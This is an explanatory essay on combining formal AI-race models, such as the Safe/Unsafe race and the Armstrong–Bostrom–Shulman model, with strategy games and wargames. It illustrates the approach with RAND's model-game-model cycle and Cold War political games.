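# Combining wargames and strategy games with formal models of AI races

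## Race models, strategy games and what each leaves out

In an AI race, companies or states compete to be the first to develop advanced artificial intelligence. The race is dangerous because a developer that uses time and computing power for precautions has less of both for getting ahead, so a careful developer may lose to a careless one. Researchers study these races with race models and strategy games. A race model is a mathematical or computational description of the competitors, who usually trade safety against speed. In a strategy game, people (or, lately, language models) take the roles of states or companies and make decisions that change the situation they face next.

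To build a race model, researchers decide in advance who competes, what each competitor can do and what each wants, then work out exactly what follows. The model therefore leaves out any move they did not think of. Players in a strategy game may well think of such a move, but a single session with one group of players does not show how likely its events were. These limits are a reason to use the two methods together, first running a game to find out what the model lacks and then returning to the model to check what the game seemed to show.

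### What goes into a race model

A modeller has to specify the actors, their possible moves, the payoff from each outcome, what the actors know when they choose, how long the race lasts (its horizon) and how risk enters. The modeller then usually looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no actor can do better by changing only its own choice.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early example, models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random from 0 to µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. A rival's success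 is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The same cut adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have probability 1/*n*. The gain and loss balance at *s* = µ/(*en*), so the team chooses that level of safety, or full safety if µ/(*en*) exceeds 1. With full enmity and µ = 1, two teams each choose *s* = 1/2 and the race ends in disaster half the time, while five teams each choose *s* = 1/5 and it ends in disaster four times in five.

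A larger µ makes the race safer because skill then matters more and skimping on safety gives less of an advantage. Lower enmity also makes it safer. Armstrong and colleagues call it surprising that the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the two-team case above, the chance of disaster rises from a half to two thirds if both teams learn each other's capabilities and their own.

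Each team in this model chooses once and never sees a rival pull ahead. Armstrong and colleagues listed a dynamic version among possible refinements, and recent modellers have built several. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any moment while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate. Both firms risk a shared disaster whenever the leader's capability exceeds the threshold. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) has labs compete for a commercial prize while sharing a hazard, so each lab gets the benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the danger. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, have firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and find a market size beyond which firms race even though reaching their goal has negative expected value.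 Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give two states the option of pausing, and argue that a moratorium serves each state's own interest once it considers losing control bad enough.

### The Safe/Unsafe race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) built a much smaller race for human participants that a reader can work through on paper. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) later gave the same race to language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*.

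Two companies develop a technology. In every round each chooses Safe or Unsafe, and neither sees the other's choice until both have committed. Safe moves a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5 steps. Each round also pays something at once, depending on both choices:

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Company plays Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Company plays Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

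The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it has a 0.2 probability of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. When it ends, the company with more steps wins a prize of 100, or each company gets 50 if they are tied.

Finally, a company that wins or ties for first may suffer a setback and lose everything it earned in the race, including both its round payoffs and the prize. Its setback risk is the share of rounds in which it played Unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk, which the experimenter fixes for the whole race. Fernández Domingos and Han used maximum risks of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. A company that finishes behind faces no setback risk and keeps its round payoffs, however often it played Unsafe.

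A company that plays Unsafe in three of nine rounds, at a maximum risk of 0.9, has a setback risk of 0.9 × 3/9 = 0.3 and covers 10.5 steps. If its rival played Safe throughout and covered 9 steps, the company wins. It then holds 113.2 (the prize of 100, 7.2 from its Unsafe rounds and 6 from its Safe ones) and keeps it with probability 0.7, so its expected payoff is 79.2. If the rival played Unsafe throughout and covered 13.5 steps, the company loses, faces no setback draw, and keeps the 9.6 it collected from its rounds.

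In each round, a company earns more by playing Unsafe, whatever its rival does. Two companies that both play Unsafe get 2.0 each, while two that both play Safe get 1.0 each. Game theorists call this ordering Deadlock. It differs from the better-known Prisoner's Dilemma, in which mutual defection leaves both players worse off than mutual cooperation. In the Safe/Unsafe race, the danger of playing Unsafe comes only in the draw at the end. Two companies that always play Safe can expect 59 each, which is half the prize plus nine rounds at 1.0. Two that always play Unsafe can expect 68 each before the draw, but the draw reduces this to less than 59 if the maximum risk is above about 0.13. At a maximum risk of 0.9, they can expect 6.8 each.

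### Moves the race has no room for

Pham and colleagues describe the game as idealised and say it is valuable because an experimenter can change one thing and see whether choices change. That control requires limiting the players' options, so a company in the Safe/Unsafe race can only go slower or faster. It can reward its rival's restraint by copying the rival's last choice, which makes a tacit truce possible, but it has no way to propose a truce.

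Real competitors and players in strategy games can do more than choose between Safe and Unsafe. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of one AI strategy game, Intelligence Rising. Those sessions included theft of model weights (the trained numbers that make up an AI system), cyberwarfare, international agreements, nationalisation and military action. Adding any of these to the Safe/Unsafe race would mean rewriting its rules.

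| Missing move | What the race would need |
|---|---|
| Theft of a rival's system | Progress that one company can take from the other |
| Treaty to go slowly | Promises about later rounds, a way to check them, and a cost for breaking them |
| Sabotage | A move that sets a rival back |
| Nationalisation | A government as an actor, with the power to take over or merge companies |
| Military action by the side that is losing | A stage after the finish, and a way for the loser to hurt the winner |

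Some of these omissions may make the model too pessimistic rather than too optimistic. Fudenberg and Koh point to earlier proposals in which the threat of sabotaging a rival's data centres holds a US–China agreement together. A race model without sabotage also leaves out this kind of restraint.

Risk in the race is also private. A setback ruins only the company that took the risks, whereas the disasters in the models of Gan and of Fudenberg and Koh end everyone's profits. Fernández Domingos and Han list private risk among their study's limitations, along with the small number of actors and the absence of regulators, reputations and public signals.

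### Structure and parameters

Every entry in that last table concerns the model's structure, meaning its actors, available moves, order of play, information and objectives. A parameter is a number within a given structure, such as the prize of 100, the 0.2 chance of stopping or the maximum risk. Analysts can try thousands of parameter settings in an afternoon, which makes a model look more thoroughly explored than it is, because changing the maximum risk cannot produce a theft if the structure doesn't include theft as a move.

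The Safe/Unsafe race shows how much a model's results can depend on its structure. Suppose each company must commit to playing either always Safe or always Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that below a maximum risk of about 0.515, the only equilibrium is for both companies to play Unsafe, and above about 0.921, the only equilibrium is for both to play Safe. Between those values, either outcome is stable because each company does best by matching the other. This seems to imply that a high enough private risk makes unconditional safety a reasonable plan.

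Adding two more plans changes the equilibria without changing any number in the rules. One plan opens Safe and the other opens Unsafe, and both copy the rival's previous choice from the second round on. Always Safe then disappears from the equilibria at all three risk levels that Fernández Domingos and Han studied, including 0.9. Against Always Safe, a rival can play Unsafe once, take a half-step lead, play Safe for the rest of the race and collect the whole prize. Over nine rounds at a maximum risk of 0.9, that single Unsafe round carries a setback risk of 0.1 and raises the rival's expected earnings from 59 to about 99. The plan that survives at 0.9 is the one that opens Safe and then copies.

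Transparency is a more consequential case. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, knowledge of capabilities makes disaster more likely, and it doesn't make the teams safer for any number of teams, level of enmity or value of µ. Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that mutual restraint becomes harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while before deploying them. Both results are correct for their models. In a race where everyone chooses once, information about a close rival only gives a team a reason to cut corners. If firms can react, a firm that sees its rival speeding up can respond in kind, and a rival that expects this has less reason to speed up. Anyone judging whether AI companies should disclose their internal progress has to decide which of these situations is closer to the real one before considering parameter values.

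The number of actors also affects the model's structure. When Pham and colleagues extended the Safe/Unsafe race to three to five companies, the two-by-two payoff table no longer worked because each company had more than one rival. They replaced it with a formula in which a company's payoff each round depends on how many of the others play Safe.

The two categories can be hard to separate, because a model can miss an outcome by excluding the relevant values of a number as well as by leaving out a move. Roussel and colleagues find two outcomes that they say the older model lacked. In one, both states would rather pause together than race together, but each fears that the other will take advantage. In the other, the leading state pauses while the one behind it races. They attribute these outcomes partly to replacing a sliding scale of safety with a choice between pausing and racing, which is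 a structural change. They also attribute them to letting a catastrophe weigh more than losing the race, which looks like a wider range for a number.

Precise outputs can mislead when they rest on assumed parameters. Gan reports that three racing labs get through the "takeoff period" (from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field) in 18 months, and that a shared rule on research would stretch this to 69 months. The 18 months come from a published scenario. Gan also assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into research, then set the strength of the contest so that they would choose that share. The model does produce the 69-month figure, but only given these assumptions, and Gan says that the numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. If the takeoff period were shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest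 would lead the labs to choose that research share.

### What happens in a strategy game

Strategy games about AI descend from military wargames. Peter Perla, an American wargaming expert, defines a wargame as a dynamic representation of conflict or competition in which people make decisions and respond to the consequences. GIDS (2021), a German defence institute's statement on wargaming, quotes him and contrasts this focus on people with operational analysis, the quantitative modelling of conflict. By Perla's definition, someone who only reads a scenario and comments on it has not played a wargame, because they have not made decisions and dealt with the consequences.

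Many AI strategy games are tabletop exercises, usually finished within a day, in which players discuss the situation and make written or spoken moves. If a team playing a company announces that it will release its new model early, someone must decide whether the release succeeds, how it affects rivals and who finds out. This is called adjudication, and in many AI strategy games the facilitator, who runs the session, does this. Adjudicators may consult dice, tables or a computer model, or rely on their own judgement. The teams then make their next moves in the new situation.

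Players' freedom to announce almost anything makes a strategy game worth running, but it also limits what the game can be used for. War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* explains that designers leave out whatever matters less to the problem, so that detail does not overwhelm the players. A strategy game therefore has its own structure and omissions, which are harder to see than a formal model's because nobody had to write them as equations. The article's rule of thumb is that a wargame is not the best approach if the answer you want is a number. It adds that games used alone do not provide validation, because they record people deciding in an artificial environment, and context and personality vary too much.

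A good game session produces a sequence of choices and the players' reasons for them. It can show that a team playing a government never considered a treaty because it assumed the other side would cheat, or that a team playing a company gave up its safety lead because of a rumour. A race model includes such assumptions and reactions only if the modeller builds them in.

How far to trust such material depends on what the game was for. Some games are meant to teach. Perla writes that the US Navy's games of the 1920s and 1930s helped train the commanders who won the Pacific war, but that a Federal Emergency Management Agency game in July 2004 does not seem to have helped the agency respond to Hurricane Katrina. A teaching game succeeds if its players leave understanding something new, and a facilitator may steer them quite hard to get them there. A game meant for analysis succeeds if somebody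 who was not in the room can learn from the game log, the record of moves, stated reasons, rulings and outcomes. Steering spoils that because the analyst can no longer tell what the players would have done by themselves.

Many games are meant both to explore possible outcomes and to teach a lesson. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, for example, say Intelligence Rising is meant to explore plausible AI futures and raise awareness of catastrophic risk. These aims are only partly compatible. If a session meant to teach people that racing is dangerous ends in a dangerous race, that is weaker evidence about races than the same ending in a session that wasn't meant to teach anything.

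### Why one playthrough is neither a forecast nor a sample

Phillip Pournelle, a retired US Navy commander who designs wargames, told a naval exposition in 2023 that a single well-designed game predicts "a" future, not "the" future (Seapower, *Shall We Play a Game?*). People who play a vivid game tend to remember how it ended, and can easily come to think that real events would end the same way. *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) describes the limit more carefully, saying that knowledge from a game is valid if it helps solve problems, and predictive to the extent that an informed decision-maker would do better than an ignorant one. Thousands of small accidents that no decision-maker controls also shape how a war goes, and a game cannot predict them.

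A single run of the Safe/Unsafe race is a poor guide to what will happen in another, even though all the rules are written down. One race in five stops after the fifth round, and about one in ten lasts fifteen rounds or more. The company with a setback risk of 0.3 loses either everything or nothing, so an observer would learn almost nothing about that risk from one race. Running the race many times solves this problem, and Fernández Domingos and Han simulated 10,000 races for each pairing that involved a plan that copies the rival. Because the rules state every probability, those runs are a true random sample of what the model can do, but they don't show how well the model matches the world.

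Repetition helps much less with a strategy game. There is no list of possible futures from which to draw sessions at random. A designer chooses the opening scenario, the organisers invite whoever can come, and a facilitator with opinions about AI makes the rulings. Within a session, one early accident affects everything after it, so ten dramatic events may amount to a single piece of evidence. Running more sessions averages out the luck of the dice and some of the players' quirks, but not the effects of whatever the sessions have in common. For example, three senior facilitators supplied all the reflections on the 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, so any blind spot they share would not average out across sessions.

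One playthrough can be enough to show that a race model is missing a move. If a team steals its rival's system, and real companies or states could attempt the same, then a model without theft lacks a move that matters to at least some people in that position. More sessions would measure how often similar players attempt theft under that designer's rules, not how often real companies or states would.

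## Running the model–game–model cycle

A move that players discover does little to improve a race model until someone adds it and works out what changes. Paul Davis, a defence analyst at the American policy research institute RAND, proposed a procedure for this in *Illustrating a Model-Game-Model Paradigm for Using Human Wargames in Analysis* (2017). It consists of building a model, running a game designed to test and enrich it, and then revising the model.

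Davis had long thought that military modellers paid too little attention to people. The Dupuy Institute's *Paul Davis (RAND) on Bugaboos* (2019) reprints his comments from a 2016 workshop. Since the 1950s, he wrote, analysts had favoured "closed" models with no human players because these gave reproducible results. They also standardised their inputs, and came to call everything "data", from facts to highly uncertain assumptions about what commanders would decide. Someone who writes down what an AI company wants and then computes an equilibrium is similarly using uncertain assumptions about people's decisions in a model with no human players.

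### The six steps

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the model and its doubtful assumptions | The model's full rules | A short list of assumptions that could change the conclusion | The list contains only parameters |
| Turn doubts into questions | Doubts about what people would do | Questions that players answer by acting, each with the model's prediction beside it | Every possible answer fits the prediction |
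| Design and run the game | Questions, scenario, players | A game log | Players ask which move the organisers want |
| Sort the results | The log and the predictions | Confirmations, omissions and contradictions | The team blames every surprise on the players |
| Revise the model | The sorted results | A new version, with a reason for each change | The conclusion has changed and nobody knows which revision did it |
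| Decide on another round | The new model and its remaining doubts | A further game, another kind of study, or a stop | New rounds add detail and leave the conclusion alone |

The first list of doubts is always too long, because every model omits almost everything. One way to shorten it is to change an assumption on paper and check whether the conclusion still holds. For example, in the version of the Safe/Unsafe race where each company commits to a single move throughout, only mutual safety is stable when the maximum risk is above about 0.921. Above that threshold, a company with an Unsafe rival does better to play Safe even though it loses the race, because it keeps the 5.4 it can expect from its rounds. Cutting the prize from 100 to 90 lowers the threshold only to about 0.914, so the exact size of the prize can stay off the list.

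The list must include the assumption that a setback ruins only the company that took the risks. Suppose instead that a single draw, at the winner's level of risk, decides whether both companies are ruined. A company that plays Safe against an Unsafe rival now keeps its 5.4 only if the rival's technology holds up. If it plays Unsafe too, it can expect 68, again only if the winner's technology holds up. Playing Unsafe is therefore the better reply at every maximum risk below 1, and both companies playing Unsafe remains an equilibrium however dangerous the technology is.

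Players can't tell the modeller whether one company's accident would ruin another, because that depends on the technology. Bartels (2017) similarly warns in *Adding Shots on Target* that military games cannot credibly predict how a new weapon will perform. Players can show whether a team that has fallen behind, and believes a rival's accident would hit it too, slows down, races harder or tries to stop the leader. The modeller should write down the model's prediction before anyone plays, because almost any result seems expected in hindsight.

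*Models of Models* (Mittal, Demarest and colleagues, 2017) recommends deciding before play which information the model needs, so that the designers can make sure the game produces it. The paper draws on a US Army study of how long it would take to mobilise the whole army, including its reserves. It also recommends building a simple simulation of the game alongside the game itself. The programmer works from the same written rules that the players will get, and the game's designer then checks whether the simulation behaves as intended. Any rule whose meaning the programmer has to guess will be unclear to the players too. Repeated runs also show whether the rules favour one outcome. Mittal and colleagues point out that such a bias may be realistic, but an outcome that the rules produce without players is not evidence of how players behave.

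Sorting the results is easiest to explain with an example. At a maximum risk of 0.9, the plan that survives in the Safe/Unsafe race is to open Safe and then copy the rival's last choice. A game could test this by letting one company team learn that its rival has skipped a safety test:

- If the team skips its own next test, the model has a confirmation.
- If the team reports its rival to a regulator, the model has an omission, because the race contains no regulator.
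- If the team keeps testing and lets the rival pull ahead, the model has a contradiction, because it includes that move and predicted a different one.

Contradictions need the most care because the team may have misread the rules or cared about something other than the prize, or the model may be wrong about how people respond to a rival's cheating. Often, only the reasons players gave at the time can show which explanation is right. Some surprises call for no change to the model. In RAND's games about defending the Baltic states, as Bartels describes them, players repeatedly realised that the capitals are so close to the Russian border that defending forces would have to be there beforehand. The players had learned something about the problem, but the game already had the geography right.

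Bartels advises making few revisions that the research question does not require and documenting all of them. Some are unavoidable. For example, if one player stood in for a whole government, the modeller may have to replace that player with an optimisation formula. Another reason to limit revisions is that moves in race models interact, as the copying plans in the Safe/Unsafe race showed. A modeller who adds copying, theft and a regulator all at once will have to remove them one by one to find out which mattered.

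Another round is worth running if the revised model's conclusion now depends on a new assumption about what people would do. If it depends on an assumption about technology, a technical study is more useful. The choice matters because tabletop wargames take enormous effort to develop and run, according to Mittal and colleagues. The need for a second study often appears only during the first, so Bartels suggests writing contracts and budgets that leave room for short follow-on work.

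### A model of conflict in space

RAND used a small game in this way before spending money on a large model. According to Bartels, the team wanted to know which conditions support deterrence in space, and had drafted a game-theoretic model of an actor's decisions to escalate or calm a budding conflict. The next stage was an expensive program that could examine thousands of cases. To check whether the model matched human behaviour before writing the program, the team designed a short manual game and asked subject-matter experts to manage a conflict that could easily turn into war.

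The model implied that anyone who felt weaker than their opponent would act more aggressively. In the game, players repeatedly escalated because they thought they had to "appear strong", which the team counted as a confirmation. Players also took some actions to signal their intentions, with little regard for operational effect. The draft model had no signalling actions, and the team immediately decided that the model needed them.

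The two results may be more closely connected than this suggests. Escalating to look strong is a kind of signalling, because it is meant to change what the other side believes. The draft model may have predicted the right behaviour for an incomplete reason, in which case it could fail once players had an easier way to look strong. A team that had recorded only the moves would have seen a successful prediction and missed this possible flaw.

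The game is also weaker evidence for the model's account of escalation than for the finding that the model leaves out signals. The scenario could easily escalate, and experts in the field may share the modellers' theory of escalation. Neither point affects the finding about signals, because a few players who signal are enough to show that the model needs some way to represent them.

### The Korean crisis study

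Davis's own demonstration concerned planning for a crisis on the Korean peninsula. The theory behind it appears in *Deterrence and Stability for the Korean Peninsula*, which came from the first year of joint work by RAND and KIDA, a South Korean defence research institute. The paper rejects simple versions of deterrence theory, in which a rational leader weighs costs against benefits and backs down. North Korea's leader might have aides who are afraid to bring him bad news, and each side might misread the other's defensive steps as preparations for attack. As evidence that weakness doesn't reliably prevent aggression either, the paper cites a count in which the weaker state started 14 of 43 twentieth-century conflicts.

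It closes with questions about South Korea's options. When should South Korea match a provocation, and when should it respond in a different way, perhaps politically or economically? When should it deliberately escalate? Which responses might North Korea mistake for escalation? The collaborators planned to study these questions by combining models of the adversary's reasoning with human exercises.

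Davis reports one full round of the cycle. The team first developed a model based on theory. It then designed a wargame and ran it in Seoul to explore qualitative matters: the options open to decision-makers, the criteria for judging those options, and the uncertainties. The game confirmed many aspects of the model but also revealed shortcomings, and the team added options and considerations to it. Davis judged that this successfully illustrated one cycle, and planned more.

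A later paper, *Nuclear-Use Cases for Contemplating Crisis and Conflict on the Korean Peninsula* (Davis and Bennett, 2021), models such a crisis qualitatively with a "factor tree" of the reasoning that might lead a national leader to use nuclear weapons first. The leader has a motive, then considers whether nuclear use would be legitimate, would succeed and would have tolerable consequences. Any one of several motives can be enough, including fear of imminent loss, hope that the enemy will capitulate, and revenge. Davis and Bennett put motive first because people who already want to act tend to answer the remaining questions in favor of acting.

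A game can easily enrich a model like this. If a player gives a reason for acting that nobody had listed, the modeller adds a branch and leaves the others unchanged. An equilibrium model is harder to revise, since one new move can change every actor's best choice. To the extent that the Seoul model was qualitative, its success shows the cycle working where revision is easiest. Revising an AI race model will probably take longer and change more of the earlier results.

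Bartels, then a doctoral candidate at RAND's graduate school, offers some evidence that the method works. She writes that a RAND team ran a series of workshops and wargames on Korean crisis stability, and that the resulting model was far more credible than the initial sketch would have been. But she and Davis were both describing their own institution's work, and a model that covers more options does not necessarily predict crises better. The same experts might also have supplied the same options by reading the model and criticising it for an afternoon. Testing this would require comparing two groups of experts, one that plays the game and one that only reads and criticises the model.

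### When to start with a game

Davis recommends his method when analysts have already captured considerable knowledge in a model, but the model may be too narrow for the issues and options that real decision-makers face. The trade-off between speed and safety among a few AI companies fits this description fairly well, because many models of it exist, but those like the Safe/Unsafe race allow few moves.

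He names three situations that call for another approach. One is when no good model exists to begin with. This is probably true of how a government would take over an AI company in the middle of a race, because a modeller would have to invent nearly all of the structure. RAND faced a similar problem with cyber-security. Bartels recounts that it used a series of games to build an initial framework of who is responsible for what. The designers varied both the players' backgrounds and the incidents so that the framework would fit more than one case.

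Another is a study meant mainly to find new ideas. A game built to test a model focuses everyone on the uncertain parts of that model, which makes it a poor way to get ideas from outside it. The last is a study in which stakeholders must help develop the model from the start. If companies and regulators are supposed to rely on a model of their own race, they have good reason to distrust one they first see when it is finished.

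Other work starts with the game instead of the model. *Understanding Future Conflict Escalation Dynamics with Analytic Gaming*, for example, proposes ways to construct a model of an escalation scenario from the results of a game. In this order, nobody has written down a prediction before the first game, so that game cannot confirm or contradict one. It produces a draft model, which then has to be tested in a second game with different players.

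*An Analysis-Centric View of Wargaming, Modeling, Simulation, and Analysis* (Davis, 2022) describes model-game-model as an important way to connect games to analysis, but not the only one. Davis pairs the game with a conceptual model and a highly simplified computational one. He also introduces "multiscenario analysis", which means running the model under many assumptions about how the adversary thinks and about the other uncertainties of a military operation. This helps with questions the game leaves open. For example, if players disagreed about what a rival wanted, the modeller can run every version they proposed instead of only the one the most persuasive player defended.

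### Perla's wider cycle

Davis's cycle combines two kinds of work to improve the model. Peter Perla had proposed a broader "cycle of research" in his 1990 book *The Art of Wargaming*, and *Rolling the Iron Dice* (Perla, Ewell and colleagues, 2019) restates it. In this cycle, analysis helps people understand the effects of weapons and concepts. Wargames help show how that understanding, along with ignorance and error, may influence what people do, and they identify further analyses worth doing. Exercises, experiments and assessments of real events show how actual people and equipment perform.

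*The Cycle of Research* (2021), from CNA, where Perla worked, says that exercises show analysts the realities of warfare and test wargames against practical limitations. Perla and colleagues cite the US Navy before the Second World War, which combined technical research, fleet exercises and games at the Naval War College. A National Academies committee likewise recommended that US defence analysts invest in a portfolio of diverse models, games and field experiments.

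The difference matters for AI races because a model and a game can agree simply by sharing the same people's beliefs. Suppose a race model includes an emergency pause, and players in the game use it successfully. Both the modeller and the facilitator may have assumed that a company can halt its training runs and secure its systems within a day. In Perla's scheme, a company would then be asked to rehearse the pause with its own staff and computers. If the rehearsal took two weeks, both the model and the game would need correcting, and further rounds between them would not have revealed the error.

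Perla and colleagues also disagree with the analysts about who should be in charge. They think the officials responsible for a problem must specify what they want to learn and decide what the results mean for them. They complain that, since the 1960s, the Pentagon has judged every method by the standards of systems analysis, which they consider too narrow for games. Davis acknowledges that analysis organisations often look down on wargames for lacking rigour and reproducibility. His narrower cycle is more practical for someone who wants to improve a race model, but a government deciding whether to sign an AI treaty needs the wider one because it has to know whether the treaty's inspections would work.

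### Blind spots the game inherits

The most serious objection to the cycle is that a game built from a model may share the model's omissions. A designer who starts from the Safe/Unsafe race will probably create two company teams and a track that shows who is ahead. The players could still propose theft or a truce, but they are much less likely to nationalise a company, because nobody is playing a government. The Seoul game shows that such a game can expose some of the model's shortcomings, but not how many others went unnoticed.

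One remedy is to let players make open moves, in which they announce any action they like instead of choosing from a menu. *Understanding Future Conflict Escalation Dynamics* contrasts computer models, which can draw only on responses loaded beforehand, with games in which people respond to the scenario themselves. Open moves help only if the facilitator takes them seriously. If the facilitator doesn't know how to resolve a theft and rules that it fails, players will soon stop attempting thefts, and the log will look as if nobody wanted to steal.

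People who worked on a model, or who learned the same theory, tend to find the same moves natural, so it helps to include outside players. An AI race game could include a diplomat, a corporate lawyer and someone who secures data centres, none of whom has read the race literature. Some of their moves will be unrealistic, so the team will need to check the surprising ones against other evidence. Bartels suggests looking at an opponent's doctrine and past behaviour, or asking a wider group of experts.

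Neither remedy changes the scenario or the list of teams, so a second design team may be necessary. Mittal and colleagues recommend having one team for the game and one for the simulation, which check each other's rules for gaps and ambiguities. These teams are not independent enough for this purpose, because they work from the same description of the process and can both miss what it leaves out. A more independent team would design its own game from the question ("what could happen if two companies race to build advanced AI?") without seeing the model.

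RAND did something like this by accident in the mid-1950s, when two of its divisions built competing versions of a Cold War game. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), the version built around game theory failed because its designers could not represent human behaviour usefully in their payoff matrices, while universities adopted the version that the social scientists created in response. The divisions held different assumptions about how to study politics, a contrast that two teams of race modellers would not have provided. A second design roughly doubles the cost of a round, so it makes most sense for the first game, before the team has spent several rounds refining a model with the wrong actors in it.

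## What Cold War games revealed about models of nuclear strategy

RAND's rival games of the mid-1950s are a good place to look for evidence that games can correct models, because one division built its game as a model and another built its own in protest. In two later cases, officials played secret games about doctrines instead of equations. One doctrine was the American hope in the 1960s that bombing would make North Vietnam give up, and the other was NATO's plan in the early 1980s to fight a nuclear war in controlled stages. None of the three cases has a complete record linking a player's move to a revised model, and the one most often described as a success is the least well documented.

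### Two Cold War games at RAND

Alexander Mood and Olaf Helmer, of RAND's mathematics division, wanted wargames that could test Cold War strategies scientifically. John Emery's *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* draws on RAND's archives to describe the design of these games. Helmer thought political experts should help set up the model and supply its data, but not use their intuition during play. He compared a human player to an analogue computer that receives stimuli from an artificial environment and returns strategic decisions.

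The players jointly ran nineteen countries, each with an economy of five commodities. They could trade, form alliances, organise strikes and sabotage, overthrow governments, and fight with conventional or atomic weapons. When the only political scientist among the players complained that the game allowed no real political action, Helmer answered that it was full of threats, bribes and intrigue. That was true, but the players could take only those political actions for which the designers had written a rule.

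Hans Speier, Herbert Goldhamer and two colleagues in the social science division thought this hopelessly unrealistic and designed their own game. They played four rounds between February 1955 and April 1956. Three State Department diplomats joined the last round, which took up nearly all the players' working time for a month.

| | Mathematics division | Social science division |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Each represented a centre of power, and together they ran all the countries | Specialists and diplomats acted as the leaders of a government or region |
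| Moves | Only those in the rules | Anything the referees considered feasible for that government |
| Information | Players could see one another's boards | Moves were secret, but referees could leak them, in part or inaccurately |
| Consequences | Fixed by the rules | Chosen by referees after each move |
| Judgement | Used by designers before play | Used by players and referees throughout |

A "Committee on Nature" supplied events outside any government's control, such as famines, inventions and the deaths of leaders. Players submitted written moves, and referees could require them to state their reasons and the consequences they expected. Referees could also restart play from an earlier date with a different move.

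The social scientists argued that the mathematicians' models still relied on judgement, hidden in the definitions of their variables. Hanley (2017), in *Changing DoD’s Analysis Paradigm*, makes the same point about the Pentagon's later computer simulations, where human decisions affect the results through the program's construction and inputs. However, Shubik and Brewer (1971), in *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming*, report the standard complaint that nobody can replicate a free-form game.

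In one round of the political game, the Soviet team modernised its forces while following an outwardly peaceful foreign policy. With no dramatic aggression to unite them, the American and European players began to question NATO's whole concept for a war in Europe. The Europeans refused to spend heavily until they were convinced that the weapons and tactics made sense. The French team's unreliable commitments exasperated the Americans. The allies eventually worked out conditions under which the United States might share nuclear weapons with them, and participants considered this analysis one of the game's most useful products.

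The mathematicians' players could also negotiate alliances, but Emery mentions no rule that would weaken an alliance if its opponent became less frightening. Playing a game can reveal this kind of omission. A model with one player on each side cannot represent how one side's restraint affects relations among its opponents.

Goldhamer and Speier (1959), in *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, concluded that political games were useful for education, for finding research problems and for testing a strategy before it was tried in reality. They thought one of the greatest benefits was that players gained insight into the pressure, uncertainty and moral difficulty of making foreign policy. Goldhamer had been more cautious about testing in his original proposal, which distinguished his intellectual exercise from a game that could test Cold War strategies quickly and effectively.

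The political game was widely imitated but had little effect on RAND's models. The State Department adopted it for training, and RAND's W. P. Davison ran a version at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). At RAND, the mathematicians moved on to games played with computers, game-theoretic models of deterrence became dominant, and the social scientists remained marginal. RAND's Strategy Assessment Center tried to build models around the concepts of political-military games only much later. *Game-Structured Analysis as a Framework for Defense Planning* describes this work.

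### Why only one of the games went nuclear

Players in the mathematicians' games started several nuclear wars. In one game, the United States and the Soviet Union attacked each other with hydrogen bombs in their early moves, and the third player, a "synthetic Middle East", then occupied them both. The political game never led to nuclear war. Davison recalled "a sense of crushing responsibility", and wrote that people who had called for bold policies in print usually became as cautious as the leaders they had criticised.

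Emery attributes the difference to the political game's realism, which he thinks engaged its players' emotions and moral intuitions. He argues that self-interest can't explain the difference, because fear of retaliation should have produced restraint in both games.

The mathematicians' own damage table suggests a simpler explanation. If a country that nobody had hit that year attacked one that nobody had hit the year before, it destroyed 50% of the target's capital and 30% of both its population and its military forces. Otherwise the losses were 30%, 15% and 15%. (The table also had a heavier level of attack, for which the damage did not depend on these conditions.) So a country that struck first and suffered retaliation would lose 15% of its people, while one that waited to be hit would lose 30%. A purely self-interested player who thought war was likely therefore had a good reason to strike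 first.

This explanation is uncertain too. The minutes that mention the early bombings date from May 1954 and the table dates from 1955, so the players in that game may have had a different rule. In any case, the two games also differed in their players, length, secrecy and refereeing, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of realism.

Later games partly support Emery. He cites Reid Pauly's study of 26 political-military games from 1958 to 1972, which followed the social scientists' model. Players used nuclear weapons in only two of them. However, they rarely called nuclear use immoral, and their stated reasons for restraint mostly concerned deterrence, practicality and reputation. Emery replies that strategists' professional language excluded moral arguments. If he is right, the players' stated reasons can't confirm his theory, because they would have given the same reasons whether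 or not they had moral qualms.

The models' omission of reputation is better documented. Pauly found that players worried about how allies, their own public and their peers would judge them, but a model of two states attacking each other includes none of these groups.

Both RAND games also left out accidental launches, so even two rival design teams can overlook an assumption that everyone at their institution shares.

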